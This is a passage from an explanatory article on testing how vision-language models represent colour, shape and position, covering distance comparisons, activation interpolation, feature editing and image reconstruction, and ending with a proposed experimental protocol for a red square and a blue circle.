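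The strip swaps by Cui and colleagues come close to this test, and Qwen2-VL's answers followed the information inside the tokens. But each question was only about what was next to the middle item. To show that a whole layout updates, researchers would need to ask about every pair of items after a single move.

### Comparing distances

If a representation mirrors a scene, distances between activations might match distances in the scene. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for testing this. The researcher proposes a shape, such as a line or a circle, and uses it to calculate the distance d that should separate each pair of values. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations x that makes

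Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

as small as possible, summed over all pairs. The remaining mismatch, which they call stress, is

S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

They measure it on examples that they did not use to find W, and compare the scores of different shapes.

For example, suppose that the activations for a square on the left, in the middle and on the right lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2. If position forms a line, the predicted distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the stress is zero. If the positions are three unrelated labels, the predicted distances are all 1. The best projection then puts neighbouring points 0.58 apart, and the stress is 0.13.

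Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to expressions of time in language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Calendar dates formed a circle, and durations formed a line with logarithmic spacing. When the question was who was born in a certain season, the same dates formed separate clusters at the last token of the prompt. So a model can represent a property continuously at one token and more discretely at another, and the result of a test depends on which token researchers examine.

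They also checked that the method doesn't find structure everywhere. In one test with three small models, the fit scored between 2.2 and 2.6 on the scale −log S, where higher is better, but only about 0.5 with randomised labels. Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions they had found made a model's answers worse, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. However, different shapes often had close scores, so choosing between the shapes required many repeated samples.

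Their experiments covered only language models. The closest results for vision-language models are the hue curve that Savietto and colleagues found and the grid of position tags that Kang and colleagues extracted. Both rely on similar comparisons.

The distance between the features of two shades of colour should grow with their difference in hue if the features are like a picture or an analogue map. If they are like a digital map or a list, the distance should be tiny when the shades share a name and large when they don't.

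Position is harder to test, because a perfect map can fail the comparison. For example, if a map marks the object's column with a 1 and the other eleven with 0s, any two states are √2 apart, however far apart the columns are, so the raw distances look like those between unrelated labels. Projection creates the opposite problem, because W can send each of the twelve states to any point, and so can arrange them perfectly on a line or a circle.

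Fitting W with whole columns left out would help distinguish a map from a list of facts. W should still work on the left-out columns if the model stores position as a coordinate, but it should fail on them if each place has its own number, because the fit would then provide no information about the missing places.

### Stepping from one value to another

Another test is to move an activation in small steps from one value of a property to another and record the model's answers. Bhalla and colleagues found the smooth changes in Llama this way, by moving between the average activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday.

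Smooth change alone is weak evidence of a continuous code. Let a and b be two completely arbitrary labels, and let

h(t) = (1 − t)a + tb

be the activation after a fraction t of the way. If the later layers compute the scores for the two answers linearly, then

log [P(b) / P(a)] = α + βt

for some constants α and β. The probabilities will change smoothly even though nothing lies between the labels.

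It's better to choose two values with a third, named value between them, such as red and yellow. If hue lies on a circle, with red at 0° and yellow at 60°, the midpoint of the straight line between them has the direction of orange and 87 per cent of the usual length. If the model uses a picture or an analogue map with this kind of colour code, it should answer "orange". If it uses unrelated labels, as in a digital map or a list of propositions, it should answer "red" or "yellow", or give no clear answer. The path must not pass through activations recorded from orange objects, because the model would then answer "orange" whatever the format.

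Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour with another in three vision-language models but did not test the steps in between. Bhalla and colleagues tested intermediate steps, but only in a language model.

### Changing one property

If colour and shape are separate elements, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) tested such a change on SigLIP 2. They swapped the red and blue channels in copies of 1,024 photographs, then looked for a single matrix Q that, applied at every grid position, turned the token vectors of each original into those of its copy.

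They required Q to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied twice, since swapping the channels twice restores the photograph. Such a matrix divides every token vector v into two parts:

v = v₊ + v₋, Qv = v₊ − v₋

The first part stays the same and can hold properties that the swap doesn't affect, such as an outline. The second part reverses, like the balance between red and blue.

The researchers then applied Q to the features of new photographs and used a separate network to turn the results back into pictures. These looked almost identical to the pictures it produced from photographs whose colours the researchers had swapped directly. Even when they let Q be any linear map, it mostly kept directions the same or reversed them, so the requirements they had imposed on Q do not explain the pattern.

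This shows that SigLIP 2 encodes colour in much the same way everywhere in the image, and that a simple operation can change the colour while leaving the shapes in place. This is consistent with an analogue map, but a digital map could also have a rule that swaps the labels "red" and "blue". The edit also covered the whole image, and Allakhverdov and colleagues judged it from reconstructed pictures, so the result is not evidence about how a language model uses the features.

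A sharper version would turn only the red square white, the same colour as the background. In the picture-like formats that Clarke describes, colour and shape depend on the same parts, so a white square on a white background would lose its outline and vanish. An analogue map with a separate sheet for edges would keep the outline. In a digital map or a list, "white" would replace "red" and "square" would stay. A model that answered "a white square" after this edit would have separate elements for colour and shape.

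### Rebuilding the picture

The most literal way to look for a picture is to try to get one back. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a network R on 115,000 photographs to rebuild each image i from its features, by minimising

‖i − R(E(i))‖²

where E is the encoder, which they left unchanged. They found that SigLIP 2 allowed significantly better reconstructions than the original SigLIP at all four image sizes they tested. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP 2's training included other tasks, such as predicting hidden parts of images. Larger input images also gave better reconstructions.

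Good reconstructions are compatible with all four formats. Some CLIP encoders turn an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 tokens of 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image contains, so the output could describe the image in great detail in almost any format. The reconstruction network also has its own attention layers, so it could learn to draw a picture from a list of coordinates.

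A network that reconstructs images from features may also invent details. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, note that features do not fully determine the image, so restoring it means generating plausible details. A sharp edge in a reconstruction could therefore come from the features or from what the network learned about edges.

*Readout Representation* (2025) describes a method that can avoid a trained network. It starts from a feature vector h and searches for input images x that minimise

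‖f(x) − h‖²

where f is the encoder. There may be many solutions, and the differences between them indicate what the features leave out. If the features of our picture formed a detailed picture, every solution should look almost the same. With an analogue map of hue and edges, properties on neither sheet could vary, such as brightness. With a digital map, the exact shade of red and the size of the square could also vary. With our five propositions, even the distance between the shapes could vary, as long as the square stayed on the left.

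This is the most informative form of reconstruction for our question, but it measures only what the features encode and doesn't show which of that information the language model uses.

### A protocol for the red square and the blue circle

The following protocol combines these tests. It is a proposal, so it comes with predictions but no results.

Qwen3-VL-8B is a suitable model because it answers questions about simple shapes almost perfectly. It encodes our picture as a 12 × 12 grid of tokens, and each shape covers a 2 × 2 block. Any edit to the encoder's output has to include the extra vectors from the encoder's intermediate layers.

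The researcher needs four sets of images:

- **Layout:** the square and the circle in the same row, with at least one empty column of tokens between them. There are 72 such arrangements and 11 possible rows, which gives 792 pictures.
- **Relations:** rows with a red square, a green triangle and a blue circle, leaving enough room for the square to move from one end to the other.
- **Colour:** the original picture with the square in 25 hues, from red to yellow in steps of 2.5°.
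- **Background:** a blank white picture, which supplies tokens for the gaps.

The researcher first checks that the model answers every question correctly on the unedited pictures. Information about an object often spills into neighbouring tokens, so the edits should include a ring one token wide around each shape, except when the aim is to cut a shape in half.

Three controls are necessary. The first is to repeat every edit that changes a direction in activation space, using random directions of the same length. If the random directions change the answers just as often, the original edit shows only that the model is easy to disturb.

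The second control for the distance comparison and the reconstruction is an encoder with the same design but random weights. It may preserve a lot of information about the pixels, so only the difference between its results and the trained encoder's is evidence about what the trained encoder learned.

The third control shuffles positions in two ways. For the distance comparison, the researcher gives each column a random label and fits W again. For the edits, they shuffle the image tokens before the language model receives them, leaving each token's contents unchanged.

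| Test | Picture | Analogue map | Digital map | List of propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank out the left half of the square | A narrower red shape | A narrower red shape | A whole square or none | A whole square, or one with a fact missing |
| Move the square past the triangle and the circle | Both relations reverse | Both relations reverse | Both relations reverse | No change until someone edits the facts |
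| Compare distances between the 25 hues | Steady growth | Steady growth | Jumps between colour names | Jumps between colour names |
| Insert the point halfway between red and yellow | "Orange" | "Orange" | "Red", "yellow" or unclear | "Red", "yellow" or unclear |
| Turn the square's red into white | No square | A white outline | A white square | A white square |
| Search for other pictures with the same features | Nearly identical pictures | Brightness may vary | Shade and size may vary | Distance between the shapes may vary |
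| Shuffle the tokens | Wrong answers about layout | Wrong answers about layout | Wrong answers about layout | No change |

A real model may well match different columns in different rows. For example, it could treat positions as a digital map does and still represent hue continuously. Researchers should therefore read the layout rows separately from the colour rows, rather than count which column gets the most matches.

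The last row is also less decisive than it looks, because shuffled tokens may still carry positions that later layers use as a functional space.

To test for that, the researcher could change only the position information in the triangle's tokens, so that it matches a place right beside the square, and then ask the model what colour the square is. If the model looks up separate facts about each object, the triangle's position should make no difference. If closeness matters, the probability of "green" should rise as the triangle's encoded position approaches the square's.
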